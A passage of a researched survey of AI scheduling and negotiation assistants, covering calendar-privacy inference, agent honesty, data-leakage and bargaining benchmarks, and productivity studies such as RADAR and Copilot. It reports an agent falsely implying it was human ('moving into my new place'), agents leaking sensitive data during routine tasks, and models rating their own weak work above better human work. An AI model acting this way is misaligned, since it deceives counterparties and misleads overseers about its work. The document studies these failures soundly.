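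A second method, SynchBB, arranges the agents in a chain. Each agent passes on a running total of how good the schedule is so far, and its neighbours can infer others' preferences from the totals. In tests that varied the number of ratings a user could choose from, SynchBB lost roughly 45% to 90% of the group's privacy, depending on the formula used to measure it. As the number of possible ratings increased, the loss fell under one formula and rose under another. The formula most favourable to SynchBB measures an observer's chance of guessing the whole schedule. Under that formula, narrowing 10,000 possible schedules to 20 counts as a privacy loss of only 5%, which seems much too low.

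The experiments covered three people, two meetings and two methods, so they cannot show that central scheduling is always more private. The scoring also treats all observers alike. An employee might rather reveal a free afternoon to two friends than to one manager, and the central agent may well be the manager's. But the experiments do refute the idea that removing the central scheduler is enough to protect privacy, which depends on how much each message lets its recipient infer.

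An agent can infer a lot about someone's calendar from a plain refusal. *Learning Others' Calendars* (Leffert, 2006) describes a program that does this, developed as part of Carnegie Mellon's RADAR project. For each slot in another person's calendar, the program lists what might be there and gives each possibility a probability. After each reply to a meeting request, it multiplies each probability by how likely that reply would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

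In one of Leffert's simulated settings, the other person says no to 10% of requests for an empty slot, 40% of requests that clash with a class, 60% that clash with a conference and 85% that clash with a seminar. If the program starts by considering all four equally likely, these are its beliefs after different replies about the same slot:

| Reply | Free | Class | Conference | Seminar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
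| None yet | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Yes | 64% | 24% | 8% | 4% |
| No | 5.1% | 20.5% | 30.8% | 43.6% |
| No, twice | 0.8% | 12.8% | 28.7% | 57.7% |

Two refusals leave almost no chance that the slot is free and make a seminar the best guess, although the other person has explained nothing. (The repeated calculation treats the two refusals as independent, which they may not be.)

Leffert wanted to send fewer messages to people who receive meeting requests but have no agent, because they find frequent messages aggravating. An agent that already has a good idea of their free times can ask fewer questions, and in simulations Leffert's program did send fewer messages. Leffert also argued that the approach helped privacy, because nobody had to transmit a whole calendar or keep it on a shared server. By Maheswaran and colleagues' measure, however, the program's success at guessing calendars is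 itself a loss of privacy, so the aim of bothering people less conflicts here with the aim of knowing less about them.

### Evasion and honesty

People limit such inferences by being vague. Someone who is free on Thursday but doesn't want to come will usually say that Thursday is difficult, and the other person usually doesn't ask why. An agent that announces its user is free but prefers not to attend will offend somebody, even if the announcement is accurate. Looking back, the Electric Elves team saw a case for letting agents be politely evasive, as people are.

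Brown and Duguid argued in *The Social Life of Information*, at the time of the early agents, that people often give up a demand even when they are in the right, because insisting on it could damage the relationship that makes further dealings possible. Designers of negotiating software tended to treat negotiation as matching supply with demand, so their agents took no account of this. Brown and Duguid pointed to experiments at IBM and MIT in which trading programs fought fierce price wars and drove human suppliers out of the market.

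Brown and Duguid were also sceptical about giving orders to software. No set of instructions can cover every circumstance, so a good human assistant sometimes disobeys one that no longer makes sense. They doubted that a program could have such judgment without living among other people. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about how people behave, so this objection is weaker now, but it still applies to an agent writing to a colleague it has never met.

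An agent can also give its user an excuse. When a group in Electric Elves needed a presenter, the agents bid for their users in an auction, and some users used their agents to avoid presenting. Leaving the matter to a program is less awkward than refusing a colleague in person. This helps the user but hurts the group, because someone else has to give the talk and cannot easily tell whether the user was busy, unwilling or unaware of the request.

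The dispute over Google Duplex in 2018 raised a different question about honesty. That May, Google played recordings of the system making phone calls, including one to book a hair salon appointment. Duplex spoke in a natural voice, with "um" and "mm-hmm" in the right places, and did not say that it was a machine. Critics called this deceptive. Google said within days that the finished product would identify itself.

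There were practical reasons for the original design. The salon needed a name and a time, as it would from a human caller, and people often hang up on automated voices. Hesitations also make a phone conversation easier to follow. But the employee who answered had not agreed to talk to a machine, and could not decide how to treat the call without knowing that a machine was making it. If the system misheard something, knowing this would also have helped the employee recognise the problem and speak more simply.

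An agent can identify itself and still protect its user's privacy. It can say "I'm an automated assistant, and Thursday doesn't suit my client," which is honest about who is calling without revealing why Thursday is unsuitable. Most people know that "Thursday doesn't suit" may hide a reason, so both parties understand the evasion in the same way. They have no such shared understanding about a machine that hesitates like a person. Inventing a dental appointment would be worse than being vague, both because it is false and because the user may meet the other person next week and know nothing about the appointment.

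An agent built on a language model may pretend to be human even if no designer planned it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of the company's employees. While arranging for a colleague to spend a day with a dog, one agent apologised for a late reply, saying that "life got busy with moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that the model had taken on the role of a person chatting online. The message did no harm because everyone in the experiment knew that agents were writing. A stranger would reasonably have believed it, even if the user had never told the agent to hide what it was.

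### What language-model agents disclose

Much research on privacy in language-model agents deals with attacks such as prompt injection. The leaks in Electric Elves happened during ordinary use, and the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea looked for leaks of this kind in newer agents. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming a new employee, arranging meetings and handling a refund. The agents could access realistic files, databases and email accounts, which also contained sensitive material that the tasks didn't require.

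The institutes checked for several kinds of failure, some of which had already occurred in Electric Elves. An agent might send harmless-looking information to the wrong audience, as Friday did with the café breakfast. It might also collect or pass on more than the task requires, fail to recognise a password as sensitive, break an organisation's rules or open records outside its task. For each task the researchers wrote 5 to 15 questions, such as whether any email contained an access key.

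None of the three agents completed all the tasks correctly and safely, though one mistake in 12 tasks was enough to fail this standard. The more useful finding is that agents often leaked information while doing the job successfully, so a user who checks only the result could easily miss the problem. An agent that fails to send an email can't put anything private in it, so Baek and colleagues left such cases out of the safety score and counted them separately.

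Agents did better in a narrower test with clearer rules. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), groups of five language-model agents scheduled a series of meetings, each with three participants. Each agent saw only its own calendar, where some entries had sensitive descriptions, such as an appointment at an eating disorder clinic. The researchers observed no agent revealing these descriptions. The instructions told agents not to share such details with people outside the meeting concerned, and the task never required the details. Baek and colleagues' agents, by contrast, had to judge for themselves which parts of a large collection of data to use and who should receive them.

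The CalBench agents still revealed when their users were busy. Zou and colleagues measured this with Maheswaran and colleagues' framework from two decades earlier, a clear case of today's researchers building on work about the old assistants. After each meeting, they asked every agent how its beliefs about the others' calendars had changed, and counted only the changes that made those beliefs more accurate. A separate model that read the messages found more leakage, so Zou and colleagues treat their figures as a minimum.

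They also tried older kinds of scheduling program on the same tasks. In one, called IMAP, everyone sends the initiator a full list of how inconvenient each slot would be, and the initiator picks the least inconvenient overall. This closely resembles Kozierok and Maes's protocol without the weights for importance. IMAP scheduled every meeting, using two messages for each, while the language models scheduled between 77% and 93% of theirs. The most private version of another program leaked nothing by its measure but scheduled fewer than half of the meetings. The privacy figures for the older programs and the language models are not comparable. IMAP is hard to improve on for a group whose members all use compatible software, but it cannot read an email from somebody who doesn't use such software.

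The results also show that secrecy can be unfair to the other participants. When some commitments were harder to move than others, GPT-5.4 Mini revealed relatively little and divided the disruption most unevenly. It mentioned its user's costs or constraints in 6.3% of cases, compared with 29.2% for the other models, so the other agents had less information about who could move something easily. It may have said little partly because the instructions prohibited agents from sharing their cost figures and told them to describe difficulties only in words. Llama 4 Maverick revealed the least in the same setting but had the fairest results, so an agent can apparently be discreet and still say enough for others to plan around its user.

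Sometimes a user wants an agent to disclose something personal. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AI Delegates with a Dual Focus*, point out that people share private experiences to build relationships, and that someone seeking a recommendation letter may need to talk about themselves. In their survey of 70 people, which covered 12 everyday tasks and 20 kinds of relationship, respondents were least willing to let an AI system represent them in intimate relationships and more willing in social and professional ones. Their caution may be justified, since a friend would probably value a confidence less if an assistant had chosen to share it.

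### How autonomy affects privacy concern

Having users review everything an agent says before it goes out would bring back the approval prompts that people stop reading. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the options in an experiment with 450 people. An agent spoke for each participant in a simulated chat with colleagues or relatives. Participants had first supplied real personal information, including things they did not want the others in the chat to know.

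Some participants had an agent that asked for approval before every message, some had one that never asked, and some had one that asked only when a second model detected something sensitive. The researchers also varied whether the agent had all the information the participant had supplied, only the parts the participant was willing to share, or none of it.

Participants were most worried about privacy when the agent knew everything. An agent that asked only about likely leaks worried them less than one that asked about every message. They also trusted it more and felt more in control, although they approved fewer messages. With that agent, their worry depended less on how much it knew. An agent that never asked worried them about as much as one that always did.

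People can feel in control and still miss leaks. Among the participants whose agents had all their information, only 62.7% recognised that the messages contained something they had marked as sensitive. The figure was 68% with selective questions, 62% with approval of every message and 58% with no approval. Each group had about 50 people, so the first two differ by only about three people. This is only weak evidence that selective questions improve detection, but good evidence that approving every message did not stop people from missing leaks.

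The detector made few unnecessary interruptions but missed about one in six of the messages it should have caught. Of 2,250 messages, it wrongly flagged 3 and missed 61 that contained sensitive information. If an agent asks its user only when the detector raises an alarm, the user never gets to review the messages it misses. A detector also has to protect other people's secrets. The participants had marked their own, but an assistant with access to a real inbox also reads secrets that other people have told its user, and those people have had no chance to mark anything.

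### Bargaining with other agents

Language-model agents have more often given in too easily than bargained too hard, which is what Brown and Duguid worried software agents would do. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, gives an agent its user's preferences for a day and has another agent request a meeting. At least three slots are free for both sides, but their preferences are exactly opposed. The other agent always opens by proposing a time that clashes with something in the user's calendar. The user's best available slot scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

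The four models tested nearly always booked a meeting, but their average scores were below 0.5, meaning they gave away more than half of the value being negotiated. They did much worse when buying a product, usually agreeing to pay close to their users' maximum price. Telling the agents to check all their information and push for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 in scheduling and 0.12 in buying, but hardly changed GPT-4.1's.

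Microsoft also compared each decision with what a simple, competent program would have done, to separate skill from luck. When buying, GPT-4.1 was careless and got a poor price in 95% of tasks. The other three models went about the negotiation reasonably well but still got a poor price in roughly 90%. A user who read their messages might have found little to criticise except the price.

An agent could score low in scheduling because it was polite. In the earlier example, a student's agent that agreed to the professor's 16:00 slot would score 0 in this test, though it might have served the student well. Microsoft acknowledges that pushing a senior executive too hard could harm a valuable relationship, and leaves measures that account for rank and rapport to future work. Kozierok and Maes's formula already included rank, in a crude form that could still help in designing such a test.

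Other studies suggest that the models aren't tactfully deferring to people with more power. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied whether the buyer or the seller had a good alternative to the deal and how much time pressure each was under. The models largely ignored these differences in their opening offers. They also tended to concede more when they were in the stronger position and less when they were in the weaker one, the reverse of what a sensible negotiator would do.

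Agents can bargain poorly even when they understand what the other side wants. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what their negotiating partners wanted. The agents used this information accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. They accommodated the other side's wishes without consistently asking for something valuable in return. Requiring them to state such an exchange before each offer made individual moves look more strategic but did not make the final agreements more efficient. Opening offers largely determined the result, which may explain part of Microsoft's finding, since the other agent always made the first offer.

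Agents can also lose value for both sides by negotiating too slowly. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, agents reached agreement in 98.9% of cases and secured 95.4% of the possible joint value, before accounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 for ideally rational negotiators. With delay included, the agents kept only 66.2% of the value, compared with 96.4% for the rational negotiators. The loss depends on how much value each extra round removes, so a few more rounds may matter little when two agents are arranging lunch.

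Getting the most from a deal is not always the best aim either. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that people appeared to trade by unwritten rules of fairness. Programs that calculated how to gain the most had many of their offers rejected, which could do harm if they had to deal with the same people again. The researchers recommend judging an agent by its conduct and its fit with other people's expectations as well as by the price, which is close to Brown and Duguid's point.

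In Project Deal, agents traded real belongings for people who knew each other. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would buy and sell, and their agents then traded without consulting them. In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. People were broadly satisfied, although one man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

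Anthropic ran three more markets at the same time for comparison. In two of them, it randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle from an Opus seller and $38 for it from a Haiku seller. Opus helped buyers and sellers about equally, whereas *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which tested older models in simulated sales, found that the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's.

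Users also had little influence over how well their agents bargained. One participant wanted a friendly agent because the other traders were coworkers, and another asked for hard bargaining and low opening offers. The agents could follow instructions about manner, and one negotiated throughout as an unlucky cowboy. But aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set, so users apparently lost little money by having a polite agent.

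People with the weaker model, Haiku, did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, though the goods were not necessarily the same. Nobody had told the employees that some of the colleagues they were trading with had a better negotiator than they did.

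## Measuring whether an assistant saves work

The employees in Project Deal showed that people can be satisfied with an agent that gets them worse prices. Researchers report accuracy more often than satisfaction. Accuracy is the share of an assistant's predictions or decisions that are right. It is easy to measure, but it gives every decision the same weight, even though a correct calendar default saves a second or two and a wrongly cancelled meeting can waste an hour of a group's time.

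The table uses invented numbers to compare two assistants over a month. One fills in details of new meetings, as CAP did. The other moves and cancels meetings, as Friday did. It wrongly cancels one meeting, and six people each lose ten minutes finding out what happened and agreeing on a new time.

| | Filling in defaults | Moving and cancelling meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 100 | 25 |
| Right | 60 (60%) | 24 (96%) |
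| Saved by each right decision | 2 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Lost through each wrong decision | 1 second | 10 minutes for each of six people |
| Result for the user | 80 seconds saved | 38 minutes saved |
| Result for everyone | 80 seconds saved | 12 minutes lost |

The second assistant is much more accurate, but the office as a whole would be better off without it, even though its user gained 38 minutes and would probably want to keep it.

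If a right decision saves time s and a wrong one loses time r, an assistant saves time overall only when its accuracy is above r ÷ (s + r). For the defaults, that threshold is 1 ÷ 3, or 33%, which is why CAP could be of some use while getting many details wrong. For the meetings, it is 10 ÷ 12, or 83%, if only the user's time counts, and 60 ÷ 62, or 97%, if everyone's does. An assistant with 96% accuracy would therefore save the user time but lose time for the group as a whole.

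The formula still leaves out the time a user spends checking decisions that turn out to be right. Counting an assistant's actions doesn't help either. The Electric Elves team, for example, knew how many meetings its agents had moved, but not how much time this saved. A more direct method is to give people the same job with and without the assistant and compare how much they get done. The RADAR project did this on a large scale.

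### The RADAR conference test

Each volunteer took over from Blake Randal, a fictional organiser who could no longer work on a four-day conference with more than 130 talks and posters. *Evaluation of an Integrated Multi-Task Machine Learning System* (Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues, 2007) describes a version of the task with 107 messages, 42 of them irrelevant. From the others, volunteers learned that the conference had lost most of its rooms for a day and a half. They had to rebuild the schedule, change catering and equipment orders to match, correct the website and send the conference chair a briefing. They also had to deal with smaller requests, such as one from someone who wanted all of Wednesday free because of opera tickets for a wedding anniversary.

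The designers gave volunteers two hours, deliberately too little time to finish everything. Outside evaluators wrote the scoring rules, which produced a score between 0 and 1. The schedule counted for two-thirds of the score, and the website and the briefing for one-sixth each. Volunteers lost points for overspending and for asking other people to give up their booked rooms. Volunteers could also earn up to $20 in bonuses, $12 of it for a workable schedule, so the pay roughly followed the scoring (Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues, 2006, *The RADAR Test Methodology*).

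This design counts the need for supervision against the assistant. Any time volunteers spent checking or correcting RADAR's suggestions came out of their two hours, and mistakes they failed to correct could lower their score.

In the 2007 paper, one group worked with ordinary tools (Outlook, an Excel spreadsheet and some web pages). A second group used RADAR without anything it had learned through use. A third used RADAR after junior members of the project had trained it by working with it. Both versions of RADAR could rearrange the whole schedule automatically and had knowledge that programmers had built in.

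The second group used RADAR without learning, which made it possible to isolate the effect of learning. RADAR differed from Outlook and Excel in many ways, so comparing only the first and third groups could not have shown whether people did better because the assistant had learned something or because a programmer had written a good scheduler. The second group's results also give some idea of how much RADAR would help a new user on the first day.

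### Results with and without learning

These are the average scores, with the number of people in brackets:

| Test | Ordinary tools | Ordinary tools and a human assistant | RADAR without learning | RADAR with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second year, Steinfeld and colleagues | 0.452 (29) | – | 0.492 (34) | 0.605 (32) |
| Second year, Freed and colleagues | 0.402 (18) | – | 0.509 (18) | 0.630 (18) |
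| Third year, Freed and colleagues | 0.409 (31) | 0.525 (20) | 0.534 (42) | 0.705 (32) |
| August 2008, Faulring and colleagues | – | – | 0.550 (23) | 0.754 (28) |

In the first row, RADAR with learning beat ordinary tools by 0.153, and learning accounted for 0.113 of that, or 74%. The 2006 report gives scores for the same 95 people under an earlier version of the rules: 0.507 with ordinary tools, 0.534 with RADAR without learning, and 0.633 with RADAR with learning. The benefit of learning was nearly as large under those rules. The advantage of RADAR without learning over ordinary tools was much less certain. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the tools made no difference, was about 9% under the earlier rules and 4% under the later ones. The usual limit for significance is 5%, so this advantage was significant only under the later rules.

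The next two rows come from *RADAR* by Freed, Carbonell and colleagues (2008), who do not explain how their second-year groups relate to the 95 people in the earlier papers. The project repeated the ordinary-tools condition to tell whether a new set of messages was harder than the last. The scores in that condition, 0.402 and 0.409, suggest that the second- and third-year tests were about equally difficult. The benefit of learning rose 41%, from 0.121 to 0.171. RADAR's scores without learning did not change significantly, so most of the year's improvement was in what the program learned or how well it used what it learned.

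In the third year, the researchers also gave some volunteers a human assistant, who shared the work and reminded them of urgent tasks. These pairs did about as well as people using RADAR without learning, and clearly worse than people using RADAR with learning. That is an impressive result for a program from 2008, but the human assistants started at a disadvantage. The researchers paired the ten assistants, all members of the experiment team, with volunteers at random, so no pair had worked together before. A secretary who had worked with the same manager for years would be a stronger competitor. The pairs also used ordinary office software, without RADAR's automatic scheduler.

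Unlike CAP, RADAR learned mostly from experts, not from the habits of the person it was helping. Before the August 2008 test, it observed experts doing the same kind of job with three other sets of messages, then used those observations to advise novices. For example, experts updated the details of rooms and events before they ran the scheduler, because running it repeatedly took time and money. RADAR suggested that order to the novices.

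Faulring and colleagues separately tested RADAR's advice on what to do next. People who had everything else RADAR had learned scored 0.706, and those who also had the advice scored 0.754. The advice helped the weakest people most. The group without it included a few volunteers who did much worse than the rest, while the group with it had none. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores spread around the average, was 44% lower with the advice.

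The later paper *Agent-Assisted Task Management that Reduces Email Overload* (Faulring, Myers and colleagues, 2010) gives the project's best-known result, that novices assisted by RADAR scored 37% better and made a quarter as many errors. The 37% matches the August 2008 test, where people using RADAR with learning scored 0.754 and people using it without learning scored 0.550. That test had no group with ordinary tools. In the third-year test, people using RADAR with learning scored 72% higher than people using ordinary tools. Neither percentage measures time saved, because everybody worked for the same two hours.

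### A mail classifier that missed half the tasks

RADAR's mail classifier, which found tasks in messages, shows why accuracy is a poor measure of usefulness. Freed and colleagues report that it was at least 90% accurate for every type of task, but any given type of task is absent from most messages. If 6 messages in 120 ask for a change of room, a program that never finds any of them is still 95% accurate.

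Precision and recall are more revealing measures. Precision is the share of reported tasks that are real, and recall is the share of real tasks that the program finds. In August 2008, the 123 messages should have received 102 task labels. The classifier found 47 of them and added 6 wrong ones, so its precision was 89% but its recall was only 46%. The people using it still did much better than those without RADAR's learning.

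The developers chose this balance deliberately. Faulring and colleagues thought that novices would have trouble recognising false tasks and might waste time on them. Freed and colleagues give a related reason for the component that filled in web forms. Repairing a wrong form takes much longer than approving a correct one, while a request the program misses takes the user no longer than it would have without the program. For experienced users, who can quickly dismiss a false task, it might be better to find more tasks and accept more mistakes.

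Scoring each component separately would also have missed how RADAR changed people's priorities. In the 2005–2006 test, 56% of volunteers using RADAR without learning wrote the briefing, compared with 28% of those using it with learning. The classifier could find the chair's request, but a volunteer still had to decide to spend time on it. Learning therefore lowered the average briefing score while raising the total score, so a chair who cared mainly about the briefing would have been worse off with the trained assistant.

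### What the test favoured

The test was fairer than many because outside evaluators chose the messages and the crisis, so developers could not prepare for particular requests. But its tasks suited RADAR. Steinfeld and colleagues write that they kept the test narrow enough to measure the technologies in the version under test. They decided against using a real conference's mail partly because it might contain no website corrections, a task RADAR was good at. Two-thirds of the score also depended on a schedule that RADAR could rearrange automatically but the comparison group had to rebuild in a spreadsheet. The results support the claim that RADAR helped with this kind of work, but they are weaker evidence that it would help with an ordinary week's email.

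The 2006 report describes other choices that affect the comparison. People with ordinary tools took part in autumn 2005 and people with RADAR in spring 2006, so participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The researchers also excluded some volunteers whose software crashed or malfunctioned. This makes sense when the aim is to measure learning, but a real user loses working time when an assistant crashes. The scores also leave out the time people spent training RADAR. Freed and colleagues thought that perhaps the biggest unknown was whether users would tolerate a poor assistant while it learned.

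In the 2006 report's survey, people rated RADAR harder to use than ordinary tools, even though they got more done with it. On a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), they gave ordinary tools 3.6 for ease of use and both versions of RADAR 4.6. Freed and colleagues report much more favourable surveys, in which RADAR's users felt more confident and correctly believed they had completed more work.

People can also overrate an agent. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 31 people tried representative tasks with two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, and were generally impressed. But someone can be impressed by an agent and still take longer with it than they would have alone.

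### Benchmarks that run without a user

Most tests of language-model agents don't include a user. The agent receives a set of tasks, and a program or another model checks the results. In their survey of work agents, Xu and colleagues give the example of AndroidWorld, where an agent passes a messaging task only if the intended message appears in the phone's database. This is much better than accepting the agent's own report, but it doesn't measure how long a user would have taken to explain the task and check the recipient's name.

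OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports both success and speed on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of general computer use. GPT‑6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task in simulations of its speed, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT‑5.6 Sol. These times measure how long the agent takes, so the speedup helps most when the user has to wait for the result. A user who is doing something else meanwhile may hardly notice it.

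A simple calculation shows what the higher score might be worth to a user. Suppose that a task takes h minutes by hand, that explaining it and checking the result take c minutes, and that the user redoes every failure by hand. If the agent succeeds with probability q, delegation takes c + (1 − q) × h minutes and saves

q × h − c

For a task that takes an hour by hand, raising q from 65.7% to 72.6% saves about four more minutes. Cutting the time for explaining and checking from 20 minutes to 10 saves ten. An agent that made its work easier to check could therefore help its user more than one with a noticeably higher score. (The calculation assumes that the user catches every failure and that failures do no damage, and both assumptions favour the agent.)

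CalBench, the meeting-scheduling test, is unusual because it also measures effects on other people, such as lost privacy and uneven disruption. But no human users supervised the agents or corrected their mistakes during the test.

A modern version of RADAR's comparison would run the same agent with and without its memory of the user, as MemPABench did. Without that comparison, evaluators could easily mistake a sensible guess by the underlying model for something the agent had learned about its user.

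### Microsoft 365 Copilot in ordinary offices

A field experiment can measure what happens over months of real work. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, studied 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. They gave a random selection access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language-model assistant built into the email, document and meeting software the workers already used. About 80% of those with access tried it. In the second half of the six-month experiment, those users spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers found no change in the amount or kind of work people did.

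This is stronger evidence of saved time than anything from the early assistants, because the workers were doing their own jobs with their own mail and had months to get used to the tool. The two-hour figure for email accounts for time spent correcting Copilot's drafts in the email program, but not for any time spent elsewhere on problems caused by a poor summary. If people do the same work in less time, they may benefit by finishing earlier, which an employer looking only at output would miss.

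Giving Copilot to individuals makes its effects on their colleagues hard to measure. Suppose Copilot lets one worker write longer emails in less time, and a colleague without Copilot spends an extra ten minutes a week reading them. The colleague is in the comparison group, so those ten minutes widen the gap between the groups and make Copilot look more helpful. If Copilot's users instead wrote clearer emails, their colleagues would also save time, and the experiment would understate the benefit.

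### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tried to measure how well models do its own staff's jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give three reasons why benchmark scores overstate practical value. Benchmarks often compare a model with earlier models instead of with people, they tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. Epoch instead chose tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It graded the results against a list of requirements, using the same standards it applies to people.

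In the October results, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT‑6 Astra led with 65% each. The November round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, covered newer versions of both. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT‑6.2 Astra averaged 65% . Yet the two newer models roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Someone using only the index would have had no reason to prefer either model for Epoch's work.

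Neither percentage means that a model could do that share of the work unaided. None of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, so the two leading models are equal again, at zero, in how many of their results were ready to use. Somebody may still be able to keep a good deal more of a draft that scores 82% than of one that scores 65%, depending on what is missing. A missing chart label takes a minute to add. But the models also struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks, and a reader may have to go through the whole analysis to discover that a report has emphasised the wrong one.

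The tasks and standards came from one organisation, so other offices might rank the models differently. The models also rated their own work above better work by people, which matters for supervision anywhere. A user who has a model check its own report to save time may be told that a poor report is good.

Hong and colleagues mention that grading this kind of work takes more effort than running an ordinary benchmark. That effort resembles the work a user must do after delegating a report, but it counts as part of running the test and does not lower the model's score.

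### Which costs each measure includes

| Measure | User's supervision | Repair | Costs to other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of predictions | No | No | No |
| RADAR's conference score | Yes, over two hours | Yes, over two hours | Only requests to give up rooms |
| OSWorld 2.0 score and speed | No | No | No |
| CalBench | No | No | Lost privacy and uneven disruption |
| Copilot field experiment | Partly, within email time | Partly, within email time | No, and may count them as savings |
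| Epoch AI's score | No | No | No |

RADAR's old test still captures more of the burden on the user than current benchmarks do, because it measured what a person and an assistant achieved together in a fixed time. Its weakness was that the other people in it were fictional, and it counted harm to them only if the scoring rules listed it. Since RADAR also asked before doing anything that others could see, the test could hardly have produced a mistake like Friday's cancelled group meeting. Agents that now send messages and move appointments by themselves need a test in which such mistakes can happen.

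Building on the Copilot experiment, researchers could give an assistant to randomly chosen teams instead of individuals, and measure the time everyone in each team spends on email, meetings and correcting mistakes. If an agent saved its user 38 minutes but took up 50 minutes of five colleagues' time, the team's total would include both. The total would leave out people outside the team, such as clients and the staff of any business the agent contacted, so the researchers would have to survey some of them as well. The experiment would need many teams, because teams differ and a serious mistake may happen only once in several months.

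## Why few research assistants became lasting products

Few early assistants lasted long outside the projects that built them, but an experiment that follows whole teams for months needs an assistant that keeps working that long. Electric Elves lost users as they graduated or moved away. It had only about ten heavy users, and an agent that reschedules meetings is more useful when the other attendees have one too, so each departure made the system less useful to those who stayed. A research group that had already published its results had less reason than a company to look for new users.

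Weak technology only partly explains why few research assistants became lasting products. In the 2010s, several services used people to do whatever their software couldn't, and at least one of them still failed as a business.

### PTIME's missing field test

PTIME, the calendar assistant in CALO, turned requests such as "next tues afternoon with nigel and kim" into soft constraints, which are conditions the program tries to meet but can relax. If everyone was busy on Tuesday, it could suggest Wednesday, a meeting without Kim, or moving something already in the calendar. Because a suggestion could move existing events, each one was a complete schedule. PTIME usually showed about ten, including some the user would probably like and some that added variety. It then used the user's choice to update its model of their preferences, and invitees could comment or propose other times.

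This design suits users who won't state their preferences, since they only have to choose a schedule. But reading ten schedules is a lot of work for one meeting, and the choice can be ambiguous. A user who picks Wednesday may like Wednesdays, or may want Kim to be there.

PTIME's builders mainly measured whether it learned. Yorke-Smith, one of the builders, explains that they did not see at the start how robust and easy to use the program would have to be before anyone could evaluate it properly. Pauline Berry and other team members reviewed the evaluation in 2017 and concluded that CALO had paid too little attention to whether its technology was useful and usable.

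The review's lessons mostly concern conditions that are hard to reproduce in a controlled test. In an office, calendars are incomplete, people already have software they like, and a colleague without an agent may answer late or not at all. People's interests also conflict. When PTIME suggested moving an existing meeting to make room for a new one, the user got a convenient slot, but someone else might have had to rearrange an afternoon.

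A field test would have shown more, but the team found that it requires a lot of extra development. PTIME became more useful as it got to know its user, so a fair trial had to last a while, and people will only use an assistant that long if it is tolerable on the first day. Developers of a learning assistant therefore have to make most of a product before they can find out whether it is worth making. CALO, a $150 million programme, could probably have afforded this for one calendar tool. But its yearly examination mostly tested what the assistant had learned, so a more convenient calendar window would have done little to raise the score.

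By 2008 some of the same people had moved closer to a product. Berry and colleagues deployed an assistant called Emma inside SRI. It combined their scheduling and learning methods with commercial calendar software, and they designed it to reduce people's effort in daily life.

### From CALO to Siri

Cheyer and Gruber (2010), two of Siri's founders, described their new phone assistant in *Siri* as "born out of" CALO, where Cheyer had been chief architect. Much of what made Siri a product came from outside CALO.

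DARPA originally wanted help for military commanders and their staff. According to Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010), DARPA asked for an office assistant because office work was the one thing all the universities in the project knew. That choice suited the researchers, who could try the assistant on themselves, but it wasn't evidence that offices wanted to buy one.

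The commercial idea came from Vanguard, a separate SRI study of the mobile phone industry. Phone companies were earning less and less from calls, and data services were not making up the difference. SRI's Bill Mark and Norman Winarsky concluded that these services were too hard to use. Vanguard produced its own prototype assistant, which could do less than CALO but was more practical. CALO was still too rough to install on office workers' computers, HuffPost reported in 2013.

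Siri inherited people and ideas from CALO more than finished software. Its founders kept the idea of an assistant that knows something about its user and about what can be done in a particular field, such as booking restaurants, but they left behind most of the office work. According to HuffPost, they also planned to give Siri more of CALO's ability to learn, so that it could offer information before anyone asked. Winarsky told Xconomy that SRI had licensed only a small part of CALO's technology to the new company. Alex Rudnicky, who led part of CALO at Carnegie Mellon University, said it was hard for the university to claim any of Siri's code, although Siri used ideas developed there and elsewhere.

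The team also had some luck. The iPhone 3GS, released in June 2009, was the first iPhone with enough processing power and bandwidth for what they wanted. Speech recognition had also become good enough to use, although the founders had expected to launch with typed requests only. Speech input mattered because, by one estimate that Winarsky quoted to Xconomy, a service lost half of its remaining users with every click, which would leave only one in eight after three clicks.

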